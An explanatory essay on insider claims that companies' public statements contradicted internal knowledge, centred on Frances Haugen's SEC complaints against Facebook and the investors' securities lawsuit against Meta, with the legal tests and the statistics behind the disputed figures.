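# Insider claims that a company's public statements contradicted what it knew: from Facebook to AI companies

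## Haugen's complaints to the securities regulator

In a misstatement claim, someone alleges that a company's statement contradicted what the company knew at the time. In a harm claim, someone alleges that a product or practice injured people, and has to prove that it caused the injury. The best-known misstatement claims in the technology industry came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In 2021 and 2022, Haugen's lawyers filed ten complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Employees of AI companies have since made similar claims, including some about safety promises and computing power.

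Haugen is a data scientist with a degree in computer engineering and a master's from Harvard Business School. Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. She gave material to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing a series called "The Facebook Files" in September 2021. On 3 October she revealed her identity in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and two days later she testified before the Senate. By then Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law group, had filed eight complaints on her behalf. The lawyers compared statements that Facebook or its executives had made to investors, Congress or the press with internal records that existed at the time.

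### The whistleblower programme and the law behind it

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) defines a whistleblower as a person who voluntarily gives the agency original information, in writing, about a possible breach of federal securities law. The person need not work for the company. Anyone who wants an award must swear to the information under penalty of perjury, and the information must lead to an order for more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30% of the money collected. Just Security reported that, by 2020, tips had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions and about $500 million in awards.

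A whistleblower can stay anonymous, but needs a lawyer to qualify for an award if they do. The SEC refuses freedom-of-information requests for whistleblowers' names but may have to produce them in court. Employers may not dismiss, demote, suspend or harass someone for filing, and nobody may stop a person from contacting the agency. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck warned that these protections might not cover the documents Haugen gave to the media, in which case Facebook could sue her over trade secrets or a broken confidentiality agreement.

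The SEC can act only on breaches of securities law, and injuring users is not in itself a breach, so a complaint about teenagers' health has to be framed as a complaint about the company's statements. The central prohibition, Rule 10b-5, bars materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness about the truth. A company is not liable for puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague to prove true or false.

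### Teenagers, exempted accounts and hate speech

In a five-page complaint about teenagers, Haugen's lawyers contrasted a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, with the company's own survey research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Zuckerberg had told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the company's platform harmed children. In the research, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram reported that the platform made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% reported the same of eating problems such as anorexia. The company also wrote in an internal summary, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

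Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, girls who struggled with the issue were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Both sets of figures can be right, since a product may help more girls than it hurts and still hurt many. The survey would be weak evidence in a harm claim because it records what girls believed caused their distress. In a misstatement claim, the same numbers show what Facebook's researchers had told the company before its chief executive spoke. The weak point of that claim is the public statement, because Zuckerberg expressed a belief. Donald Langevoort, a securities law scholar at Georgetown, said in *Facebook Faces a Public Relations Crisis. What About a Legal One?* (Kang, 2021) that the hard part would be proving misrepresentation where the company may only have offered opinion or puffery.

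The conflict is easier to see in the complaint about "XCheck", or cross-check, because it does not depend on a question about psychology or politics. Facebook had maintained that its rules applied to everyone and that it removed violating content "regardless of who posted it". It gave the fact-checking site Snopes (2021) the same assurance about candidates for office. Inside the company, cross-check put nearly a million high-profile people, pages and organisations on a separate track, and staff reviewed less than 10% of the content on it. An internal report quoted by CBS News stated that for a select few "we are not enforcing our policies and standards". In one case, a revenge porn video posted by a prominent influencer got 56 million views before Facebook took it down. Facebook responded that cross-check added a step so that staff could accurately enforce the rules on content that needed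 more understanding. That may explain why the system existed, but it is inconsistent with the company's assurance that there were no exceptions.

The lawyers compared Facebook's public figures on hate speech with its internal ones. Facebook's transparency reports said that it removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified before anyone reported it, and Zuckerberg cited 94% to Congress. One internal study estimated that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, while another document put deletions at under 5% and described even that as optimistic. The public figures are percentages of the hate speech Facebook found, and the internal ones are percentages of all hate speech on the platform, so both can be accurate. The complaint therefore depends on whether the public figures misled people about how much of the total Facebook removed. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge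 of this work, responded with a different measure, saying that hate speech had a "prevalence" of 0.05%, down by about half in three quarters.

Just Security recounts an episode that ties this complaint to investors more closely than most. Before the 2021 annual meeting, shareholders asked for an evaluation of how Facebook dealt with false and divisive content. Facebook opposed the proposal as unnecessary, and one reason it gave shareholders for voting against it was the disputed rate at which it found hate speech proactively.

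### The other five complaints of 2021, and two more in 2022

The remaining complaints from 2021 follow the same pattern, with varying success.

| Subject | What Facebook told the public | What Haugen's documents contained | The figure that matters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election and the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | It removed language and accounts that incite violence | Staff acted on a sliver of such speech; recommendations led a new conservative test account to conspiracy pages | Action on under 1% of speech inciting violence; 2 days to the first conspiracy recommendations | Kang; CBS News |
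| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking the right corrective action after the violence in Myanmar | Without software to detect abuse in Hindi and Bengali, it missed much anti-Muslim incitement | Nearly two-thirds of 2.8 billion users speak a language other than English | Just Security; CBS News |
| "Meaningful social interactions", a 2018 change in how Facebook ranked posts | The change favoured friends and family and limited divisive content | The new ranking helped outrage and misinformation to spread | Staff projected 30–50% less misinformation without it | Just Security |
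| Human trafficking | It had policies and technology to prevent trafficking | Investigators found traffickers using the platform to recruit, arrange and exploit | All three stages of trafficking (no percentage) | CBS News |
| User numbers | Duplicates were roughly 5–10% of monthly users | Existing users had opened a large share of a sample of 5,000 new accounts | 32–56% of the sample | Just Security; Kang |

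The trafficking complaint is the weakest example of a contradiction, because a company can truthfully say it has a policy against trafficking even if it enforces that policy badly. The lawyers instead argued omission, saying that Facebook knew of the problem before Apple threatened to drop its apps and before a BBC exposé in 2019, and did not tell investors. The figures in the complaint about user numbers also need care, since the share of duplicates among new accounts will differ from the share among all accounts. That complaint's documents on advertising are more telling. Facebook charged for some campaigns by the number of people reached, but its model failed to account for people with several accounts. An internal report predicted that a correct count would shrink the audience by 5 to 8% in most broadly targeted campaigns of this type.

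In February 2022 Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints based on the same documents. One concerned climate change. Facebook executives had spoken on earnings calls of fighting a "global crisis", but the complaint alleged that climate misinformation was prominent on the site and that the company had no clear policy on it as late as 2021, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen’s lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors*. The other complaint contrasted executives' praise for the company's removal of harmful COVID-19 content with internal communications about how far that content was spreading. Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower’s New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags* reported an internal survey in which around one in three US users recalled seeing misleading content about the virus and voting. The survey measured what users noticed, so it does not contradict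 a claim to have removed a lot of harmful content. The climate complaint has a similar weakness, because a commitment to fight a crisis is very close to puffery.

### Why an investor would care

Each complaint had to argue that the hidden facts were material. According to Just Security, the one about teenagers gave three reasons. If teenagers and parents learned the truth, they would use the platforms less, and advertising revenue and returns would fall. Some shareholders would refuse on ethical grounds to own such a company. And investors might stay away for fear that harm to children would bring stricter regulation.

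Howard Fischer, a former SEC trial lawyer, read redacted copies of the complaints and was not persuaded. In *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*, he called the predicted loss of users and revenue a "fairly speculative future harm". Facebook's shares fell roughly 5% in the weeks around the disclosures, which is some evidence against his view, but the fall followed a month of terrible press, so it is unclear which revelation, if any, investors were reacting to. Some investors also supported the ethical argument. NorthStar Asset Management, the New York State Comptroller's Office and other funds moved to strip Zuckerberg of his majority voting power. But the legal test is whether a reasonable investor would care, and showing that some investors did is not enough.

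Later events have supported the argument from regulation more than the others. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to investors for the quarter to March 2026, warns that plaintiffs in lawsuits over young users are seeking sums that in certain cases reach "the high tens of billions of dollars". Strictly, what matters is how the risk would have looked to an investor when Facebook made its statements, but it is now hard to argue that the fear was fanciful.

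Fischer also objected that Facebook had mostly claimed to be doing its best and had never guaranteed a clean platform. He argued that disagreement among staff about whether the effort was adequate would not amount to fraud, and he wanted documents containing an admission that the public statements were deliberately false. This objection greatly weakens the complaints about the Capitol riot, ethnic violence and COVID-19, but it does much less damage to the one about cross-check, where an internal report described the exceptions that the company had denied making.

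Securities lawyers most liked Haugen's complaint about user numbers, which had the least to do with anyone's safety. Fischer told Kang it was the strongest he had seen. David Rosenfeld, a former senior SEC enforcement official quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach*, also thought it was much closer to the agency's usual business than her other complaints. The money at stake is clear, because advertisers pay by audience and investors value Facebook on its growth.

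### Why a public harm went to an investors' agency

Haugen went to the SEC partly to protect herself. Her lawyer, John Tye, recalled in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that his first advice was to file with the agency, because a filing triggers protection against retaliation under Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier law on corporate fraud. He also thought the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Haugen hesitated because she didn't want to take an adversarial approach to the company. She later told Kang that she went to the agency because Facebook had "lied to regulators and their investors".

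Other legal routes were more limited. *When Even the SEC Can’t Police Bad Behavior*, in Chicago Policy Review, pointed out that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from much liability for what users post. It quoted the columnist Matt Levine's line that "everything is securities fraud", meaning that almost any corporate misconduct becomes a disclosure case if the company has shareholders and has kept quiet about it. In 2019 Facebook had already paid $100 million to settle SEC allegations that it failed to disclose the misuse of user data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Also in 2019, before Haugen's complaints, the National Whistleblower Center (2020) helped a confidential whistleblower petition the SEC, arguing that Facebook had deceived shareholders about its efforts against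 hate and terrorist groups.

The drawback of this route is that it treats harm to victims as evidence that shareholders were misled. In the trafficking complaint, people forced into domestic servitude matter because their situation was a business risk that Facebook kept from shareholders. If the company had described the problem fully in its filings and then done nothing about it, this complaint would have had little to allege. The remedies also go to shareholders. Just Security counted $850 million returned to harmed shareholders under the programme by 2020. A girl with an eating disorder has no claim on such money, and an SEC victory would not have decided whether Instagram made her ill.

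### What the SEC did

No SEC enforcement action over Haugen's complaints is on public record. The agency told *60 Minutes* that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. Tye told reporters in 2021 that the SEC was communicating with Haugen's lawyers, and Marc Fagel, a former head of its San Francisco office, thought the agency was almost certainly looking into the matter. Meta has since told investors that, beginning in September 2021, it faced government investigations and requests about a former employee's allegations and release of documents, but it did not name the agencies involved. In the part of its 2026 filing on securities matters, Meta mentions no SEC charge or settlement arising from the allegations.

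This does not amount to a finding in Facebook's favour. The SEC may have investigated and found too little, decided that the materiality argument was too novel, or spent its resources elsewhere, and an outsider cannot tell which. Others made more visible use of the documents. Investors began suing in October 2021, and part of that litigation was still going in 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*, reported that whistleblowers who took and shared Meta's documents were crucial to the cases state attorneys general brought against the company.

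Later insiders at social media companies also complained to the SEC. In July 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, filed complaints with the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. He alleged that Twitter had deceived regulators, investors and its own board about "extreme, egregious deficiencies" in its defences (Schweller, 2022). Twitter called this a "false narrative" (Zahn and Katersky, 2022, *Whistleblower alleges Twitter deceived regulators on security and spam*). Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, filed a 78-page complaint with the SEC in April 2024. She alleged that the company had built a censorship system in the hope of operating in China and had considered giving the Chinese government access to users' data (Engadget, *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool*).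 Meta answered that its interest in China was no secret and that it had dropped the ideas it explored. Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, complained to the SEC in November 2024 and sued Meta the following year. The company replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted (Bloomberg Law, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*). Wynn-Williams is now in court as well. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta is punishing her for her disclosures to regulators and Congress and in her memoir, partly through an arbitration case that seeks millions of dollars from her.

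## What has to be shown: a false statement compared with a harm

On 5 October 2021 Haugen told the Senate that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy and much more". *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) quotes that testimony alongside her complaints. Her claim to the Senate was about the harm itself, whereas in the complaint about teenagers her lawyers alleged that Facebook had misled investors about the harm, which calls for very different evidence.

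During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone objected that Haugen "did not work on child safety" and had no direct knowledge of it, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021). That is a reasonable objection to testimony about harm, but it matters much less to the complaint, because the evidence was Facebook's own documents, which a reader can compare with Zuckerberg's words without trusting Haugen.

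### The steps of each claim

Anyone making a misstatement claim has to get through five steps.

| Step | What the claimant needs | In the complaint about teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The exact words, the speaker and the date | Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, March 2021 |
| Internal document | A record from the same date or earlier | Survey slides that staff shared in November 2019 |
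| Same subject and measure | Both concern the same thing, counted in the same way | Partly: he spoke about harm, and the slides recorded girls' opinions about harm |
| Knowledge | The speaker knew what the document contained | Staff circulated the slides, which does not prove that Zuckerberg read them |
| Audience | People whose decisions the truth might have changed | Investors, if they feared losing users or facing new regulation |

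A private investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has more to prove. Park (2023), in *ESG Securities Fraud*, gives the Supreme Court's list: a material misrepresentation or omission, scienter, a connection with buying or selling a security, reliance on the statement, an economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. The investor therefore has to show an effect on the share price, but not on anyone's health. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it sues.

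To show harm to the same girls, a claimant has to establish how much they used Instagram and what they saw there. The claimant also has to show an injury that someone other than the girl can confirm, such as a diagnosed eating disorder, and that Instagram caused it. Causation depends on what would have happened to the same girl without Instagram. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it by comparing groups of people, ideally assigned at random. Without random assignment, the comparison can easily mislead, because if unhappy girls spend more time on Instagram, heavy users will look worse off than light users even if the app has no effect on them.

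### Two true figures about hate speech

Facebook's figures on hate speech show why the public statement and the internal finding must use the same measure. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50. Its software found 47 of those 50 before any user reported them, and users reported the other three.

- Proactive rate: 47 ÷ 50 = 94%
- Removal rate: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

Both figures are true. The 950 posts still on the site aren't counted in the proactive rate, so 94% is compatible with almost any removal rate. If the company removed 500 posts and its software had found 470 of them first, the proactive rate would be 94% even though the company was removing ten times as much. The proactive rate can also rise when the company removes less. If it stopped acting on users' reports and removed only the 47 posts its software had found, it could announce a proactive rate of 100%,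 but its removal rate would fall to 4.7%.

The two figures would conflict if the company said, "We remove 94% of hate speech." Accounts of what Zuckerberg told Congress differ on this point. Just Security says the complaint cites testimony that Facebook removed some 94% of hate speech. In Kang's account of the March 2021 hearing, Zuckerberg said Facebook removed more than 90% of the hate speech it found. Whether the statement was false or at most misleading depends on whether he limited it to hate speech Facebook found, so anyone checking the claim needs the transcript rather than a summary.

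A company can also break Rule 10b-5 with a true figure, because the rule forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading in the circumstances. Someone who reads "94% found proactively" beside a definition of the term can understand it. But the shareholders whom Facebook asked in 2021 to vote against an evaluation of its record needed to know how much prohibited content got through, and nobody can work that out from the proactive rate.

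Facebook's best defence is that it had explained the proactive rate before Haugen complained. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) said that the first published rate, 23.6% at the end of 2017, was a share of the hate speech the company had removed. In November 2020 Guy Rosen told reporters that the real question was "What do we miss?", according to WABE's *Facebook Says It's Doing A Better Job Of Catching Hate Speech*. After the leak, Rosen's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) said that the rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". These explanations help Facebook answer anyone who read them, but they also show that a senior executive understood the weakness of a number that Zuckerberg was giving to Congress. A judge later considered the same figures in the investors' lawsuit against Meta.

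Rosen preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to hateful content. Facebook's first published estimate, in November 2020, was about 0.1%. At the 0.05% that Rosen cited a year later, someone who looked at 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days. Prevalence is more useful to most readers, but the company can lower it without removing anything, by showing suspect posts to fewer people. It therefore does little to answer a complaint about removals, but it is good evidence against the broader suggestion that Facebook was doing nothing.

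### The research behind "one in three teen girls"

The line about body image and one in three teen girls comes from a set of slides dated November 2019. Facebook released the slides in September 2021, with its own notes on each, as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. The researchers surveyed Instagram users aged from 13 to over 65 about 22 kinds of difficult experience. They asked each person six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had had such an experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. People who answered yes to at least one got follow-up questions about a single experience, and rated Instagram's influence on it on a five-point scale from "made it a lot better" to "made it a lot worse". Fewer than 150 teenage girls, in six countries, answered the follow-up on body image.

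*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), Meta's published reply, gives the full result. Of these girls, 22% felt Instagram had made their body image issues better and 45.5% felt it had made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who felt it had made them worse. Even if the researchers had picked 150 girls at random, sampling error would put the true figure between about 25% and 40%. They did not pick the girls at random or adjust for people who declined to answer. The figure also describes only girls who had already reported a problem. If half of all girls on Instagram had body image issues, a third of that half would be one in six of all girls on Instagram.

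The 13.5% figure that Haugen's complaint gives for thoughts of suicide and self-injury appears to have the same restriction. Raychoudhury reports that among girls who said they struggled with such thoughts, 38% felt that Instagram made things better and 49% felt no impact, which leaves 13%. Fewer than 200 people of any age rated the intensity of that experience in the survey, so the percentage must be based on a small number of teenage girls.

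In a separate study from October 2019, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) reviewed the study's slides in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* and counted 1,221 American and 1,282 British teenagers in the online survey. According to Facebook's notes on the slides, 16 teenagers reported suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram, about 0.6% of everyone surveyed, which Facebook rounds up to 1%. The chart's percentages are higher because they exclude teenagers who reported none of the listed problems and those who had problems but said that none began on Instagram.

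The same study included focus groups with 40 teenagers. One slide called their tendency to blame Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted". But the researchers had recruited people with bad experiences, and the discussion guide included a question on how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Fitton and colleagues also found charts that merged the answers to two questions without explaining how.

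Raychoudhury's broader defence was that the slides were for colleagues who understood their limits, that researchers deliberately highlighted the worst results to help the company improve the product, and that none of the work measured causes. This defence is mostly right about the statistics but less fair to The Wall Street Journal (2021), which broke the story. Raychoudhury complained that the newspaper had not made clear that the "one in three" were girls with body image issues, but its sentence ended with the words "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". Later accounts left out this qualification. Just Security's summary of the complaint refers to one in three teen girls, and Kang's report to one in three teenagers surveyed.

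Outside researchers were sceptical of the method too. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that most teenagers say yes if you ask whether phones or social media harm them. When Odgers and colleagues compared use with objective measures in a study of 2,100 adolescents, they found little or no connection. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, surveyed a nationally representative sample and got a more favourable answer from self-reports as well. In that survey 43% said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said worse. (NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its financial supporters.)

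Facebook had stronger evidence than the November 2019 slides. In February 2021 it surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries, and 37% of teenage girls reported often or always seeing posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, according to *Research on Instagram and Teens* by Fairplay, a campaign group. The survey is large enough to remove the objection about sample size, but it still records what girls believe about how the posts affected them.

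A harm claim requires evidence of cause, and an experiment called Project Mercury provided better evidence of it than any of the surveys. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week, and those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta obtained the documents, and they allege in their filing that the company then called off further work, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee insisted that the study did "show causal impact on social comparison". Meta answered that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company, meaning that people report feeling better after giving up Facebook because they expect to. This is a real difficulty, because participants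 always know that they have given up Facebook. The study also lasted only a week and concerned Facebook, not Instagram, so it falls well short of proving that Instagram injures teenage girls.

By publishing the slides, Meta confirmed that it had the "one in three" finding in November 2019, whether or not the finding was right. The quality of the research still matters to the misstatement claim because Zuckerberg testified to a belief, and weaker research makes it easier to believe he was sincere. A chief executive who had seen only a survey of fewer than 150 girls could honestly doubt that the platform harmed children. Facebook's notes on the slides are limited evidence of what the company thought in 2019 because it published them in 2021, after the scandal began. A 2019 memo listing the same weaknesses in the research would be much better evidence.

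Insiders have a stronger case when the public statement is about the evidence itself. A company that says "We have no research suggesting this" is making a false statement if it has such research, even if that research is poor. Zuckerberg came close to such a statement in March 2021, when he said it was "not at all clear from the evidence or research" that social networks polarise people. But his statement could still be true if the company's studies pointed in different directions.

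### How the claim ranks against others

People who favour misstatement claims often regard them as the easiest insider claims to verify. One way to test this is to compare what an outsider would need in order to check each kind of claim. The table lists the claims from easiest to hardest to check.

| The insider's claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What may still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
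| The product has a fault that others can reproduce | The product and a description of the steps | How many people it affects, and whether the company has fixed it |
| A contract contains a certain term | A genuine copy, or another person who signed one | What the term means and whether the company kept to it |
| A public statement contradicted what the company knew | The statement, a genuine internal record, and enough context to compare them | Who knew, and whether it mattered to anyone |
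| A product injured people | Data on users and on comparable people who did not use it | Whether the product was the cause |
| The safety culture is poor | Accounts from many employees and a standard to judge them by | Whether the accounts are typical and what "poor" means |
| A catastrophe is coming | A model of the risk that other experts accept, or time | Nearly everything, until it happens or fails to |

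On this ranking the misstatement claim comes third. An outsider can check whether Facebook's recommendations lead a new conservative account to conspiracy pages by opening one, without a leaked document. Part of a contract claim is nearly as easy to check. One of Haugen's documents, quoted by Just Security, concerned an advertising deal that guaranteed 90% of a target of a million accounts. An employee asked whether Facebook would owe a penalty if it reached 900,000 accounts but only 800,000 people. Anyone with the contract could read whether the guarantee covered accounts or people, but they would need Facebook's internal data to learn how many people saw the advertisement.

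Some steps of a misstatement claim are also much harder than others. Matching a dated quotation to a dated document is fairly easy. Proving what an executive knew may take emails and sworn testimony, which outsiders don't have. They may not have the document either. When Just Security analysed the complaints in October 2021, nobody had publicly released the records they relied on.

Outsiders also see only the documents that the insider chose to copy and those the company chose to publish in reply. Facebook executives told Kang that millions of other documents could counter the ones Haugen took. A company can't refute a clear contradiction just by saying it has many other documents, but a single pessimistic slide may represent only one team's view, and an outsider can't tell without seeing what other teams wrote.

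Insiders can make some claims that are easier to check than a misstatement claim, such as those about faults that anyone can reproduce or terms that anyone can read, but these tend to cover only part of what worries them. When the worry is a large danger that a company has hidden, a misstatement claim is easier to check than the main alternatives, which are harm claims, accounts of culture and predictions.

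### Risks that have not yet materialised

Unlike a harm claim, a misstatement claim can be made before anyone is injured, because a company can misdescribe a danger years before anything goes wrong. Park's main example is the mining company Vale, whose Brumadinho dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that its dams were in an "impeccable" state. According to the SEC, it had calculated the probability of a collapse, knew that this probability was unacceptable under international standards, and had predicted 240 deaths. It had also put the risk in a "Business Risk Matrix" available to its board. Vale's statements and its internal assessments predated the collapse, and they would have contradicted each other even if the dam had never failed. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case.

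Park wants courts to decide whether such a risk is material by applying the test from the Supreme Court case *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), which weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude. In its simplest form, the test multiplies the two, so a 2% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $200 million. A reasonable investor might well want to know about that risk, even though the loss will probably never occur. Park would combine the test with a sliding scale, so that the more specific the company's assurance, the less the claimant should have to prove about the size of the risk.

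Park also argues that a company should not be liable for failing to disclose an event if nobody can put a meaningful probability on it, because the company then knows no more about it than its investors do. This excludes many warnings about AI, where informed people disagree enormously about the odds of disaster. It has less effect on claims about precautions. If a company announces that it tested a model for a dangerous ability and no such test took place, an insider can show that the announcement was false without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Whether an investor would have cared about the missing test is a separate question.

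In practice, most cases come after the harm. Private investors have to show a loss, so they usually sue after a disaster has brought the share price down. Even the SEC sued Vale only after the dam collapse. A whistleblower's complaint is one of the few ways to raise the contradiction earlier, because a regulator can act on documents alone.

The more serious limitation is that a company can describe a danger accurately and carry on creating it, or lie about something that never hurts anyone. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed a claim that Transocean, owner of the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had misled its investors. Strauss (2022), in *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, quotes the judge's warning that the ruling had "no bearing" on the company's liability for the accident, because the two issues were "wholly separate". A ruling for the investors would not have settled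 that liability either.

Langevoort (2019), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, found no clear duty to disclose the risk of a disaster. Under Rule 10b-5, a company has a duty only once it has said enough about that kind of risk for its silence on the rest to mislead. Strauss concludes that companies can usually escape liability more easily by being vague or saying nothing. They might also avoid calculating the risk at all. Park thinks that is unrealistic for public companies because investors and regulators press them to report such risks. Park's answer seems fair for a mining company with engineers and an established standard for dams, but weaker where there is no accepted way to calculate the risk.

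### Securities law as a substitute for regulation

Haugen's lawyers were using a method that commentators had argued about for years. Levine wrote in 2019 that securities fraud had become "a universal regulatory regime". Levine added, in a passage quoted by the law firm Cooley (2021), that it is often easier to punish bad conduct as securities fraud than to regulate it directly.

Strauss measured how common this is by reading almost 500 class actions, in which investors sue as a group, from 2010 to 2015. In about 16.5% of them, people other than shareholders, such as patients or the owners of faulty cars, were hurt most directly. Courts dismissed these suits less often than others, and the average settlement was more than twice as large. Strauss is not convinced that this shows the cases were strong. Government action accompanied 60 of 68 such suits, so the investors' lawyers had damaging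 facts ready to use, and a company facing several opponents at once has good reasons to settle.

The best argument for the method is that it sometimes penalizes conduct that nothing else does. In about a fifth of these cases, shareholders recovered money when neither the victims nor any regulator did. But the median settlement in that group was only $3.2 million, close to what scholars think companies pay to end a weak lawsuit. Some of those companies may have escaped other penalties because they had done little wrong.

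A settlement leaves the injured people with nothing. It also compensates shareholders poorly, because the money comes from the company and its insurers, so shareholders partly pay themselves. Strauss also points out that shareholders may have little reason to stop a company from cutting corners on safety. Cutting corners can raise the share price for as long as nobody notices, and if the truth comes out, shareholders can recover some of their losses in court.

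Fox and Mitts (2022), in *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation*, object to the way courts measure the damage. Vale's securities lost 25% of their value after the dam collapsed, but the collapse would have been ruinous whatever Vale had said beforehand. Fox and Mitts argue that courts should ask how much the false statement inflated the price, and that the price change when the company made the statement is often the better measure. A reassuring sentence in a sustainability report may have inflated the price by close to nothing.

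Defenders reply that courts already dismiss too many of these cases, and for poor reasons. Park argues that judges have used puffery as a shortcut and reached opposite conclusions about similar statements. Todd (2026), in *The Form of ESG Securities Fraud*, adds that environmental, social and governance (ESG) statements differ from financial ones in content and form, and that judges neglect the context, including whether the company had to make the statement or volunteered it. Kovvali (2024), in *ESG and Securities Litigation*, thinks the debate has focused too much on materiality and should turn to reliance. Courts usually presume that investors relied on a market price that the misstatement had distorted. This presumption fits an investor who lost money on an inflated share, but not one who bought it on ethical grounds and would have refused it at any price had they known the truth. Park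 leaves open whether securities fraud law protects the second investor. This is a problem for the argument in Haugen's complaint that some shareholders would not want to own a company that harms teenagers.

Other scholars would change what companies must disclose rather than stretch fraud law. Strauss recommends more specific reporting of operational and social risks, which would leave less room for vagueness. *Socially Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior* (2026) calls changes to securities and pension law, including mandatory disclosure of a firm's social impacts, at least modestly more promising than shareholder votes on social questions. Rose, in *A Response to Calls for SEC-Mandated ESG Disclosure*, objects that such proposals are broad and vague, and that the SEC could not act on them in a principled way without confronting contested questions such as what a corporation is for.

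Lipton's *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2019) goes furthest, and is probably the most relevant to technology companies. Lipton writes that earlier reformers wanted companies to report to the general public, but settled for reports to investors because they expected investors to stand in for everyone else. Lipton calls that compromise "no longer tenable" and wants disclosure meant for the public. Part of the reason is that Congress and the SEC have made it easier to raise capital without a public company's reporting duties, so a business can now become enormous while publishing very little. An insider at such a company may have plenty of internal documents but few public statements to compare them with.

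## Sixty statements tested in the investors' lawsuit against Meta

In 2021 Meta's executives were giving interviews, posting online, testifying to Congress and briefing investors every quarter. A group of shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5, alleging that 60 of the executives' statements were false or misleading. The Ohio Public Employees Retirement System and PFA, a Danish pension company, led the lawsuit, which drew on the same leaked documents as Haugen's complaints. On 30 September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín allowed claims over 14 of the statements to proceed and dismissed the rest.

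The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives the judge's reasons. The ruling decided only whether the lawsuit could continue. At this stage a judge takes the investors' factual allegations as true and hears no witnesses, so whether a statement survived the motion does not show whether it was true.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 required the investors to identify each statement they challenged, explain why it was misleading, and give specific facts supporting a strong inference of scienter. The Act also normally stops investors from obtaining a company's documents until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so these investors relied heavily on extracts that The Wall Street Journal had printed.

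| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements that survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Algorithm and content moderation | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Instagram and young users | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 23% |

The total could be 15, because the judge counted Statement 49, about Instagram, as adequately pleaded but left it off the final list. Meta never contested that statement.

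The investors' lawyers chose the 60 statements, and several repeat each other, so 23% is not an estimate of how often leaked documents contradict a company. The count also doesn't measure how much Meta could lose, because a single false statement can support a claim for the whole loss it caused. Law firms described the result differently. The title of A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2024) emphasises the dismissed claims, while the investors' lawyers at BLB&G wrote in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* that the court had "denied in substantial part" Meta's motion.

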